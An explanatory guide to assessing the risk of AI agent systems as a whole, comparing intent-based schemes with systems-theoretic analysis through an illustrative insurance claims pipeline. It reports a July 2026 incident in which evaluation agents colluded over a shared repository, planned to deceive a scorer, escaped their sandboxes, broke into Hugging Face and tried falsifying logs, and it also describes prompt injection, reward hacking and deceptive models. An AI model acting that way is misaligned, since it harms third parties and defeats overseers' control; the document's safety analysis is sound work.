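# How to assess the risk of autonomous AI agents at the level of the whole system

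## What an agent system is and what it means to judge its risk by intent

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. Organisations use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents. A group of agents can cause serious harm even when no user asks for it and every component works as designed. Assessors who consider only whether the user or the model intended harm will miss such cases.

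### The agent and its parts

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines an agent by the loop it runs in. The model works out how to make progress on a task, calls a tool, reads the result and uses it to decide what to do next, so it can drop a strategy that is not working. A program that sends a model one prompt and prints the answer is not an agent under this definition, because it has no loop. Reid and colleagues also caution that saying an agent "plans" means only that it produces output people would associate with planning if it came from a human. This caution is relevant to any method that tries to determine what a model wanted.

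A language model by itself only produces output. The software around it, called the harness, turns that output into actions and feeds the results back to the model as input. The harness can also hold an action until a person approves it, which lets an operator decide how much the agent does alone. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?* that autonomy depends on the system's configuration rather than its tools. For example, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code can run with permission prompts or in a mode that skips them, with the same model and tools in both cases.

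Tools are functions that an agent can call. Stein sorts them into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Stein collected 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the dominant open standard for connecting agents to tools. Over those sixteen months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Stein could not see whether agents called the tools after download, so these figures measure what people equip agents to do.

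Memory lets an agent keep more information than its model can read at once. The agent can then work on a task for days, but a wrong note from Monday can also affect what it does on Thursday.

An agent system also includes permissions. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) models an agent as a tuple, A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the model, T the set of tools, E the environment in which they run, and P the agent's authority and privileges. On this account, security risk arises when P exceeds the minimum the task needs and the excess authority passes through tool calls, especially when text from an untrusted source influences those calls. An operator can therefore change the risk considerably without changing M, for example by giving write access to an agent that could only read. The paper explicitly covers risks that arise while agents operate as intended. The tuple leaves out the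 people who watch the agent and the other agents around it.

Other agents often enter the system through delegation. An agent with the right tools can start further agents and give them parts of its task. Commercial coding agents already do this when one instance splits a job among several workers that run in parallel. Two running copies of the same design count as two agents because each has its own context. Reid and colleagues hold that a parent agent should generally pass down only a subset of its own authority, and that someone has to govern the new instances for as long as they exist.

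Several agents form one system once they can affect what each other does or knows, whether through structured requests between programs, messages in plain English, or a folder they all read from and write to. A firm can therefore have a multi-agent system that it never decided to build. When Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026, they found no organisation that deliberately connected agents across several business functions, but they noted that different employees' productivity agents may already interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

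Suppose an insurer runs its claims through three agents. An intake agent reads the claimant's documents and fills in a case file, an assessment agent compares the file with the policy and recommends a sum, and a payment agent transfers the money. A claims manager has to approve any payout above a set amount. The agents share only the case file and never message each other. By the criterion above, they are still one system, which also includes the file store, the permission to pay and the claims manager.

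### Loss, hazard, failure and risk

An assessment must distinguish a loss from a hazard, though people often use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) treats a loss as an outcome that the system's stakeholders regard as unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst conditions in its environment.

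Suppose someone drives down a motorway ten metres behind a lorry. The loss would be an injury in a collision. The hazard is the gap, which is too short to stop in, and the worst condition is that the lorry brakes hard. Risk combines how likely the injury is with how bad it would be. A failure would be some part of the car not doing its job, such as a leaking brake line. The hazard exists even though nothing on the car is broken. A failure can also happen without endangering anyone, for example if a brake line bursts while the car is parked on level ground in a garage.

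The meaning of "hazard" varies in the AI literature. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, use it for the source or cause of a potential harm, which might include the lorry. The definition in Carlucci and colleagues is more useful to an assessor, because a driver can change the gap but not the lorry. Reid and colleagues define a failure mode as a specific way in which a system can fail, and a risk factor as a condition of the deployment that makes failure more likely. A firm can still deploy successfully when a risk factor is present. They also observe that the same failure mode may justify quite different safeguards in two deployments, because the consequences may be more severe in one than in the other.

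### Judging risk by intent

Judging risk by intent means assessing whether the user, or the model, intends a harmful outcome. François and colleagues apply this test to builders and users. A system its builder tuned for harm is like a weapon and is likely to do harm in any setting. A general-purpose system is more like a hammer, which people can use to hurt others on purpose or hurt themselves through carelessness. They concede that a user's intent is hard to discern and may change over time, so they also consider how capable the user is.

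The most fully worked-out scheme of this kind comes from Google DeepMind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan against severe harm, meaning incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity, and distinguishes four areas of risk.

| Area | Who intends harm | What drives the risk | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user, against the developer's wishes | A hostile person | Keep dangerous capabilities out of that person's reach |
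| Misalignment | The model, which knowingly acts against the developer's intent | A hostile model | Better oversight in training, with monitoring and access limits in case training falls short |
| Mistakes | Nobody | A complicated world, of which the model knows too little | Testing, staged release, automatic checks on actions |
| Structural risks | Nobody | Incentives, culture and the interplay of many parties | New norms and institutions, case by case |

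Their example of misuse is a hacker who uses a model to help attack critical infrastructure. A misaligned model might give confident answers that it knows are wrong but that survive human scrutiny. A mistake would occur if an agent running a power grid burned out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Structural risks are harms, such as a gradual transfer of political and economic decisions to AI systems, that changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented.

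Shah and colleagues sort risks by intent to group harms that respond to similar remedies, and a hostile user and a hostile model call for different ones. Against a hostile user, the developer can train the model to refuse. That does not work when the model is the adversary, because refusal depends on the model itself. The developer then needs oversight good enough to detect when the model's output is deceptive, and limits that hold whatever the output is. They deny that the resulting areas form a categorisation, because the areas do not cover everything and can overlap. For example, a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which is both misuse and misalignment.

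A model "knowingly" causes harm, and so counts as misaligned, when it does so for what Shah and colleagues call intrinsic reasons. These are factors that the system could in principle predict and that must therefore lie in the model or its training. The model need not be able to state the reason, as long as researchers could train a probe to detect it in the model's internal activations. A lending model with a learned bias against a minority group is misaligned in this sense, though it would be odd to say that it wants anything. If a model jokes about death to a user with no information that the user is at a funeral, the reason is extrinsic and the harm counts as a mistake. So even this scheme does not depend on intent in the ordinary sense. Shah and colleagues say that because misalignment is a property of the model, examining the model is enough to assess it, at least for specific inputs.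 For misuse, mistakes and structural risks, one has to examine the deployment around the model.

The paper addresses only two of its four categories of risk. It sets aside structural risks because each tends to need its own remedy, often one that no developer can supply. It sets aside mistakes because ordinary safety engineering already handles accidents well, and because its threshold for severe harm is so high that a fatal self-driving car crash would not meet it. Both decisions are reasonable for a company worried about catastrophe, but they do not carry over to an organisation that borrows the four categories for its own deployment. Our illustrative insurer would regard ten thousand wrong payments as a disaster, and the argument for setting mistakes aside does not apply at that scale.

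The insurer example also shows how much remains to be investigated after a risk is put under a heading. It is misuse if a claims handler instructs the agents to approve a friend's false claim. It is misalignment if the assessment agent, which was rewarded in training for closing files quickly, reports checks it did not make. It is a mistake if the payment agent pays a dead policyholder because nobody passed on the death notice. It is a structural risk if repair shops adopt agents that learn what insurers' agents will accept, and prices gradually rise everywhere. In each case the insurer pays out money it should not have, and the heading mainly helps it identify whose conduct to correct.

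In practice, the intent-based approach starts with what users ask for. Shah and colleagues would first test whether a model has a dangerous capability, since a model without it needs no safeguards against its misuse. If it has one, developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, add classifiers that watch for suspicious use, and restrict access to vetted users. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, then tries to get past these safeguards. The team is given advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, to make up for the far greater effort a real attacker might put in. Refusal training is of limited use in a business process, because "Pay the claim in this file" is the same request whether the file is right or wrong.

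Testing a model's motives is harder. In an alignment stress test, a red team tries to disprove an assumption in the plan for aligning the model, and may also build a model with a particular flaw for others to study. Interpretability research, which tries to understand a model's internal workings, might one day reveal whether a model behaves well only to pass its tests, but in 2025 Shah and colleagues judged the field too young for that. In a control evaluation, the red team trains or prompts the model to attempt harm and the developer observes how far it gets, so the developer doesn't need to know the model's own motives.

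### Judging risk by the system

System-level analysis treats the agents, their permissions, data, shared infrastructure and human overseers as one unit, and identifies which states of that whole would lead to a loss, regardless of what any agent or person intended. Carlucci and colleagues, who study coding agents inside an AI company, include in the system the developers who prompt the agent, the pipeline that admits its code, the monitoring, and the policies that configure all of these. The idea comes from safety engineering. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing have long recognised that a hazard can arise from interactions between components even when no component has failed.

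In the insurer's system, when a claimant attaches no invoice, the intake agent follows its instructions and enters the claimant's own estimate in the amount field. The assessment agent, also as instructed, treats a completed amount field as verified. The claims manager sees only large payouts. Every part meets its specification, yet the system pays sums that nobody has checked. Shah and colleagues could correctly classify this as a mistake, but an assessor would learn from that classification only that nobody intended it. The problem is a mismatch between what the intake agent enters and what the assessment agent takes it to mean, and an assessor would not find it by examining either model alone.

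Supporters of judging risk by intent have a serious reply. In addition to relying on good motives, Shah and colleagues propose treating the model as an untrusted insider, with access controls, logging and sandboxes (sealed environments that restrict what a program can reach). They argue that defences strong enough to stop an adversary should also stop mistakes. That seems right for many harms. A cap on transfers, for example, stops an erroneous payment of a million as well as a fraudulent one. But the argument works only for harms that an adversary would think of pursuing. If the three agents pass difficult claims back and forth so that valid ones sit unpaid for months, the claimants suffer a real loss that a defence designed to stop a thief would not be set up to detect.

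Carlucci and colleagues used three methods of system-level analysis, including Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which models a system as controllers and the processes they control. They report that capability evaluations, alignment benchmarks and tests of a model's propensities would have revealed none of their findings. This is plausible because the findings concern delays, reviewers and missing responsibilities, which are outside the model. However, they analysed a generic company reconstructed from public documents, and they say they have not confirmed that the hazards occur in practice. Their result is a reason to analyse the whole system, but it doesn't measure how often the system goes wrong. They present their methods as a complement to model testing.

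François and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their work on open models, holding that safety is at least as much a property of the system as of the model. They argue that nobody can assure the safety of AI without considering its intended use. If they are right, a model's developer cannot complete the assessment for the insurer that deploys it. According to Stein, the model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, and the tools determine whether that tendency becomes a harmful action.

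The analysis still accounts for intent. It treats a fraudulent claimant as one of the worst-case conditions under which a hazard in the claims pipeline leads to a loss, along with a week in which storms triple the number of claims.

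## Where intent fails to predict harm

If intent is only one of the conditions that lead to a loss, knowing it cannot settle whether a system is safe. The argument runs as follows:

1. An intent-based analysis infers how dangerous an agent system is from the aims of its users and its models.
2. Whether the system does harm also depends on the agents' permissions, the data and infrastructure they share, the timing of their actions and their effects on one another.
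3. Any of these can change while every aim stays the same.
4. So the aims alone do not determine whether the system does harm, and an analysis of aims is not sufficient.

It follows that intent alone does not predict harm, but this conclusion is modest, because a single pair of systems with the same aims, only one of which does harm, would establish it. It does not show that intent is irrelevant or that harm without bad intent is common. A claim that such harm is common would need counts of incidents, and the available counts are poor.

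### Testing the premises

Few people hold premise 1 in its pure form. Shah and colleagues, who sort risks by intent, also test what a model is capable of and restrict what it can reach. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) classify harm by the intent of the operator, the person or organisation that deploys the agent. They state that intent is separate from how severe the harm is and from whether the operator is responsible for it. The argument therefore applies to an organisation that approves a deployment solely because it has vetted its users and read the developer's alignment results, and does not refute either paper.

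Examples for premise 2 are easy to find in Chocron and colleagues' classification. They sort cases with a malicious operator by target: computer systems, individuals, groups of people, shared resources such as open knowledge projects, and other AI systems. They sort cases with a well-meaning operator by the source of the failure, because intent cannot distinguish those cases from one another.

- The source may be the agent. A customer-retention agent finds that guilt-laden messages reduce cancellations, and it escalates until it is harassing people.
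- It may be the operator's configuration. A price-monitoring agent sends millions of queries an hour to another firm's server and slows the service for everybody else.
- It may be the environment. A web page contains an instruction that an attacker planted, and a browsing agent that reads the page starts sending data to the attacker.

These cases are hypothetical, but the price-monitoring agent is enough to support premise 2. The operator wants prices, and the agent fetches them. Nobody would object to one query an hour, but a third party suffers a loss at several million an hour, even though the aims are the same. The retention agent is a less clear example, since one could reasonably say that its aim had gone wrong.

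An agent with good aims can keep overloading someone's server because it lacks the information to notice. The price-monitoring agent, for example, may see only its own requests. This answers the objection to Premise 3 that continued harm must mean an agent's aims are bad. Changing permissions can also increase the potential harm without changing anyone's intent. Suppose that, in a week of storms, the insurer raises the limit on payouts made without the claims manager's approval from £5,000 to £50,000, so that claimants do not have to wait. Everyone still wants to pay valid claims correctly, and the three agents in the claims pipeline run on the same models with the same instructions. But an unverified estimate in the case file can now lead to a payment ten times as large before any person looks at it.

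A better objection is that an agent's surroundings can change its aims, so the two do not vary independently. This happened in the Hugging Face incident described below. But it makes intent-based analysis harder, because the aims an assessor measures in a test may not be the aims the agent has in use.

### Harm on benign instructions

The user's intent is the easier part to test, because researchers can give an agent plainly harmless instructions and watch what it does. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* with computer-use agents, which operate a computer's files, settings and applications for a user.

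Jones and colleagues define an unintended behaviour as an unsafe behaviour that departs from what the user wanted and arises from harmless instructions, in an environment that no attacker has manipulated. The user need not have explicitly forbidden the behaviour. They point out that nobody can list every constraint in an instruction, so the agent has to infer some of what the user wants. They also require real harm, so a merely pointless action does not count. The study concentrates on actions that compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems.

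The definition leaves out plain mistakes. Jones and colleagues do not count a case where an agent means to save a file but clicks Delete, because they expect more capable models to stop making such errors. They count a case only if the agent makes a concerted effort towards the harmful result, and they look for evidence of this in the reasoning the agent writes as it works. In their main example, a user asks for a login account with restricted rights. The agent misreads the task and turns on password login for the whole machine, which makes every account on it easier to attack.

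To find such cases, they built AutoElicit, a search procedure on top of OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks. A language model examines a task's starting state and proposes a harm that could plausibly occur there, along with a small change to the instruction that would make the harm more likely, such as leaving a requirement unstated. The agent then attempts the task with the changed instruction, and an automatic evaluator judges the record of its actions. If no harm occurred, the procedure uses that record to revise the wording and tries again, under rules meant to keep each instruction realistic and benign.

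Jones and colleagues started their search from 361 changed instructions, some for tasks in the operating system and some for tasks that span several applications. With Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, the search produced harm from up to 72.5% of the operating-system instructions and up to 60.8% of the multi-application ones. It also produced harm with the larger Claude 4.5 Opus and with OpenAI's Operator. People then verified 117 of the instructions that caused harm, and Jones and colleagues report that these also caused unintended behaviour in a range of other leading agents.

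These rates measure how often a persistent search finds a harmful variant of an instruction, not how often agents do harm in ordinary use. The search succeeded for 72.5% of starting points, each of which a language model had designed to go wrong. Estimating the rate for ordinary use would require knowing how often real users write instructions like these and how often an agent does harm on a single attempt, neither of which can be derived from the elicitation rate. The rate for ordinary use could be far lower and still matter to a firm whose staff give agents thousands of loosely worded instructions a day. Excluding plain mistakes, on the other hand, leaves out some real harm, since a user whose agent deletes the wrong file suffers a loss whether or not the agent reasoned its way to the deletion.

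The study by Jones and colleagues shows that a benign user does not guarantee a benign outcome. It doesn't show the same for a benign model, because they count only cases in which the agent works towards the harmful result. They describe these cases as failures of goal alignment, although they trace them to misread instructions rather than to the agent's own motives. Shah and colleagues define "knowingly" broadly enough that some of these cases would probably count as misalignment. The evidence that the agents acted deliberately is also limited, since, as Jones and colleagues concede, a model's written reasoning may not faithfully reflect how it arrived at an action.

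### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There are two detailed accounts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents behaved. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI's own technical report covers the company's infrastructure, safeguards and response.

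From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can exploit a given vulnerability in a piece of software. An agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the software protects. Each agent ran in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the others, and the agents were instructed to use only the specified vulnerability. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

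The benchmark's developers had unintentionally made many of the tasks impossible, because the specified vulnerability could not yield the flag. Agents given these tasks looked for other ways to get the flag and noticed that they shared a software repository with agents in other sandboxes. On 8 July one of them left a message there asking for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

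The group soon worked out how to generate flags without solving the tasks. However, the agents had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag and fail them for cheating, so they set out to deceive the scorer. One agent with a large computing budget began assigning work to others, and hundreds of agents ended up on projects it had organised. Some agents looked to Hugging Face for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked.

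On 11 July this search became an attack. The agents exploited flaws in shared software to reach the internet, then used exposed credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's production systems. They also experimented with falsifying parts of their own logs. About 700 agents took part, and they obtained production credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Most of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators do not know, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible.

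No user had asked for any of this.

### What the agents' aims explain

An agent's aims and beliefs here are those a reader would attribute to it from its written reasoning. In that sense, the agents' aims explain a good deal about the incident, which was not merely an accident. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they expected the group's research into cheating to be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI traces part of this to training. The internal model had sometimes earned reward by probing its surroundings for unintended shortcuts, and this behaviour grew more common during one of the training runs that produced the model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model.

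The agents wanted a passing score, but that aim does not explain why cheating on a test turned into an attack on another company. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents feared, so an agent could have passed by submitting a generated flag. The attack arose from a false belief about the scorer. Even if an assessor had known in early July that these agents wanted high scores and would cheat to get them, the assessor could hardly have predicted the compromise of Hugging Face's servers.

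The agents' aims are also hard to establish after the fact. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and that many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. Both accounts draw on far more of the agents' written reasoning than an assessor could expect to have before a deployment. Yet they differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face, so an assessment that depends on identifying motives in advance is likely to be unreliable.

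### What the rest of the system explains

Shared infrastructure explains why one agent's attempt to cheat grew to involve hundreds of agents. The repository existed so that agents could install software packages. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, its makers did not design it to prevent users from communicating, and the minimal permission needed to install a package was enough to leave a message. OpenAI had already erased the messages on an earlier board by replacing the repository with a fresh copy on 6 July. Around the same time, it removed a shared credential from new workloads. A new board appeared two days later because the agents could still write to a place that other agents could read.

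The board also changed what individual agents were working towards. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the group information. Others recruited agents whose budgets had nearly run out and pressed them to take such risks. When Wijk and colleagues drew 30 agents at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the main coordinating agent. Evaluating one agent alone would not have revealed a willingness to sacrifice its score for others, because there would have been no other agents to help. This dependence of aims on surroundings, which threatened premise 3, is also a reason not to rely on a single measurement of a model's intent.

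The design of the evaluation contributed too. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to find and join the board. Broken tasks and large reasoning budgets are ordinary features of an evaluation, and neither is a goal of the agents or of anyone at OpenAI.

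OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The agents ran without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in OpenAI's products. They also lacked the usual system prompt (standing instructions that precede a user's request) and the automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before the agent carries them out. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested it on.

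The hundredfold difference is weaker support for premise 2 than it appears, because the production prompt tells a model to stay within bounds and so may change what the model aims at as well as what it can do. The automatic reviewer comes closer to holding aims fixed, because it can stop an action whatever the reason behind it. But OpenAI applied it to finished runs, and agents this persistent might have looked for another way if an action had been blocked. OpenAI is also reporting on its own products.

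The agents were still running in July because OpenAI had missed earlier signals. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using the repository to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic brought the repository down, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, repaired the flaws it had found and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. At the time, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. OpenAI accepts that, in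 hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

Nobody can rerun the events of July with the same agents and a better-isolated repository, so we cannot know how much each factor contributed. But OpenAI could have removed the impossible tasks, isolated the repository's users or kept the evaluation suspended after 5 July. Any of these changes might have interrupted the sequence without altering the agents' aims.

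Wijk and colleagues acknowledge limits to their evidence. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, did much of the reading. These agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies but are not confident they would have caught one. They could not query the internal model, most transcripts were missing some activity, and they could not rule out undetected tampering with the records.

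OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They add that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, which affected some judgement calls in drafting. Their remit did not cover how effective the safeguards were or how the behaviour arose in training. The account of how the agents reasoned and coordinated therefore has independent support, but the account of safeguards and missed signals relies largely on OpenAI's own statements.

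### What intent still tells an assessor

A defender of intent-based analysis could reasonably cite the Hugging Face incident. The agents knew that they were acting outside their instructions, which counts as misalignment in Shah and colleagues' classification, so the price-monitoring agent is a better example of harm in which every aim was good. A developer who took misalignment seriously might also have assumed a hostile model and asked what the agents could reach from inside their sandboxes. That would have been the right question, because the developer could answer it by examining the repository, the credentials and the network, without knowing what the agents wanted.

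Intent also matters once harm has occurred, since courts and regulators commonly treat deliberate harm differently from carelessness. Chocron and colleagues show that it also affects how to trace a harmful agent to the account behind it. Their proposed method is to place distinctive content where the agent will read it, then ask the company that hosts the model to search its logs for that content. An unusual string of characters is enough if the operator means well, but a malicious operator can filter such strings out, so the investigator has to build the signal from features of the content that the agent needs for its task. A warning may then be enough for a careless operator, but acting against a malicious one requires evidence that will stand up in a legal process.

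Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from an AI system's mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because they think ordinary safety engineering already handles accidents well. They set mistakes aside for the same reason. If they are right, a developer with limited time should address misuse and misalignment first. The Hugging Face incident does not contradict them, since it involved misalignment and fell well short of their threshold of harm to humanity.

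Severe mistakes are expected to be rare, but this expectation is a judgement rather than a measured frequency. It also depends on people carrying out ordinary safety practice, so an organisation cannot cite the low expected rate as a reason to skip that work.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) does not give the shares of incidents that came from intended use and from misuse, so its counts cannot settle which should take priority. The study collected 9,001 incidents involving AI systems of all kinds, not only agents, and matched 1,901 of them to filings that the companies involved had made to the US securities regulator. Its labels cover the type of risk, who suffered the harm, where it arose and which organisation provided or deployed the system, but not whether people were using the system as its makers intended.

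The nearest figure is for the category of malicious actors and misuse, which accounts for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901. Much of the gap arises because no provider or deployer is recorded for 1,706 of the category's 3,828 incidents, so there is no company filing to match. The category also omits some hostile acts. When hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of Instagram accounts, Allmendinger and colleagues classed the incident as a security vulnerability. So neither percentage can be used to calculate what share of harm was intended or unintended. The incidents also come from databases that depend on media coverage, and the media are more likely to report a deepfake scam than a pipeline that overpays without drawing attention.

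### When intent analysis is enough

To decide whether an analysis of intent is enough, an assessor can take one possible loss at a time and assume that all the users mean well and that no model works towards anything its instructions rule out. The assessor then asks whether the loss could still occur, either in the system as it stands or after a plausible change in the agents' permissions, what they share, when they act or how many run at once. If it could, the assessor has to examine the rest of the system as well as intent. If it could not, the danger lies in the aims of users or models, and the assessor can concentrate on those.

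A chatbot that has no tools and shows its answers only to the person who asked can still contribute to harm, with or without bad intent. Someone might deliberately use its advice to poison a neighbour. This loss requires a user who means harm, so to prevent it the developer can concentrate on who is asking and what the model will refuse. A patient might also follow a wrong answer about a dose. Screening users will not prevent this, because it can happen even when everyone means well. In the illustrative claims pipeline, a false claim that a member of staff submits on purpose is like the poisoning, because it requires bad intent. An unverified estimate can be paid even when nobody intends harm, and the higher approval limit makes that loss worse without changing what anyone wants.

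## Setting the system boundary, the losses and who can act

To find out whether a loss could occur while everyone means well, an assessor first needs to list the possible losses, draw a boundary around the system and record what the agents inside it can reach. If these choices leave out a hazard, the assessor is unlikely to find it later. The assessor also needs to know who has the power to remove each hazard.

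Suppose the illustrative insurer receives 10,000 claims a month. The intake and assessment agents can both flag doubtful claims, and the assessment agent now sets the amount that the payment agent pays, instead of only recommending it. A team of human reviewers has taken over the approvals that the claims manager used to give. They check every claim that the assessment agent values above $2,000, which comes to 3,000 claims a month, or 30% of the total. They can check 4,000 a month, so they have room for 1,000 smaller claims that either agent has flagged.

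### Whose losses count

Carlucci and colleagues analyse an AI company that uses coding agents on its own software. They define six losses and concentrate on two: the loss of intellectual property and the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or codebase. Both are losses to the company, but the same event can cause a different loss for people outside it. If a thief copied the company's model, for example, the company would lose its property, while everyone else would face a powerful model spreading without control. Carlucci and colleagues treat society as a separate, higher-level stakeholder and keep its losses off the company's list, arguing that mixing the two levels would blur the boundary and make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements anyone could act on.

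They concede that this seems to understate the stakes. An organisation that lists only its own losses can also miss harm that costs it nothing. If the assessment agent undervalues a thousand claims by $50 each and nobody complains, the insurer is $50,000 better off. The insurer should therefore list its claimants' losses beside its own, since its own system causes them and it can prevent them. The warning about diffuse analysis applies better to losses that depend on many other organisations, such as premiums that rise across the market because repair shops' agents have learned what insurers' agents will accept. The insurer can note that it contributes to the rise and raise the problem with a regulator, but it can't write a requirement that would prevent it.

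That gives the insurer three losses:

- It pays a claim that it does not owe, or pays too much.
- A claimant with a valid claim receives too little or waits too long.
- A claimant's medical or financial details reach someone with no right to see them.

Loss of control is not on this list, although Carlucci and colleagues count it as a loss. The insurer would care about a payment agent that nobody could stop because of the wrong payments it might make, so loss of control is a hazard here. An AI company whose agents can alter its monitoring and training has more reason to value control for its own sake. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that identifying losses and drawing boundaries take judgement, and that other analysts would plausibly choose differently. An assessor should record the reason for each choice so that others can challenge it.

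### Where to draw the boundary

The narrowest plausible boundary for the insurer includes only the three agents. Sending a claim to a reviewer then counts as a safe outcome, because whatever happens next is outside the system. If storms tripled the number of claims to 30,000 for a month and the usual share were above $2,000, the reviewers would receive 9,000 large claims but could check only 4,000. The other 5,000 would have to wait, which harms claimants, or get only a glance. An assessor can find this hazard only if the boundary includes the reviewers, their capacity and the rule that sends them work. In the Hugging Face incident, a boundary around one agent's sandbox would likewise have left out the software repository where the agents found one another.

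The widest boundary would include claimants, repair shops, banks, rival insurers and the developers of the models. The assessor could then list higher repair prices caused by automated claims handling as a hazard. The corresponding requirement would be that repairers' and insurers' agents must not together push prices up, but nobody at the insurer could build or test that. With a narrower boundary, the assessor can require that the payment agent not pay an amount without an invoice unless a reviewer has approved the amount, which an engineer can implement and test.

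Carlucci and colleagues put the boundary at the edge of the company. A deployer can apply the same idea by including everything it can change that affects whether a listed loss occurs. For the insurer, this means the agents and their instructions, the case files, the payment credentials, the reviewers, the $2,000 rule and the managers who set it. The claimants, the bank and the model's supplier are outside the boundary. The insurer treats their actions as conditions the system has to withstand, such as a false claim or an unannounced change to the model.

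The insurer will still rely on some safeguards that outsiders operate, and it should record each one as an assumption. Carlucci and colleagues list the controls they assume their generic company has, such as human review before agent-written code enters the codebase. Where their analysis relies on a control that outsiders cannot verify, they say the company needs to disclose that reliance.

How much detail to include is a separate choice from where to draw the boundary. Carlucci and colleagues keep their model coarse because splitting monitoring, code review and access control into all their parts would make it too dense for an exploratory study. The insurer could start by treating the review team as one unit, and divide it later if a hazard depends on how reviewers share their work.

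An organisation can also change the system to fit a boundary it can analyse. The drug company MSD describes doing this in a case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Many of MSD's software suppliers now build agents into their products. By default, MSD confines each agent to its supplier's platform, because the supplier may not have thoroughly tested what the agent does across platforms.

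### What the agents can reach

Conventional risk management requires a full list of a system's activities before anyone approves it. As Reid and colleagues point out, nobody can write such a list for an agent with a broad remit. It is easier to list what the agent can reach, since at any moment it has a limited number of tools, accounts and files. For the insurer, the inventory might begin like this:

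| Agent | Can read | Can change | Holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Claimants' documents, case files | Case files, flags | Login to the file store |
| Assessment | Case files, policy records | Amounts, flags | Logins to the file store and policy database |
| Payment | Case files, claimants' bank details | Payment status | Credential for the insurer's bank account |

An assessor can identify some of an agent's powers only by reading the inventory together with the rules of the process. Because the $2,000 limit applies to the amount the assessment agent sets, that agent also decides which unflagged claims a person will see. If it mistakenly valued an unflagged $19,000 claim at $1,900, the system would underpay the claimant without sending the claim to a reviewer.

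Claimants can influence the payment agent without direct contact, because the intake agent copies text from their documents into a file that the payment agent reads. To find such paths, IMDA recommends taint tracing, in which the assessor maps every workflow to track how untrusted data moves through the system.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with its counterparts in Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, gives a hypothetical example of the harm that indirect reach can cause. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to gain the agent's authority, alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal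 because a trusted agent carried out every action. An inventory with a separate rating for each tool would have listed this one as low risk, so the assessor has to record what authority each tool could gain from the agent that calls it.

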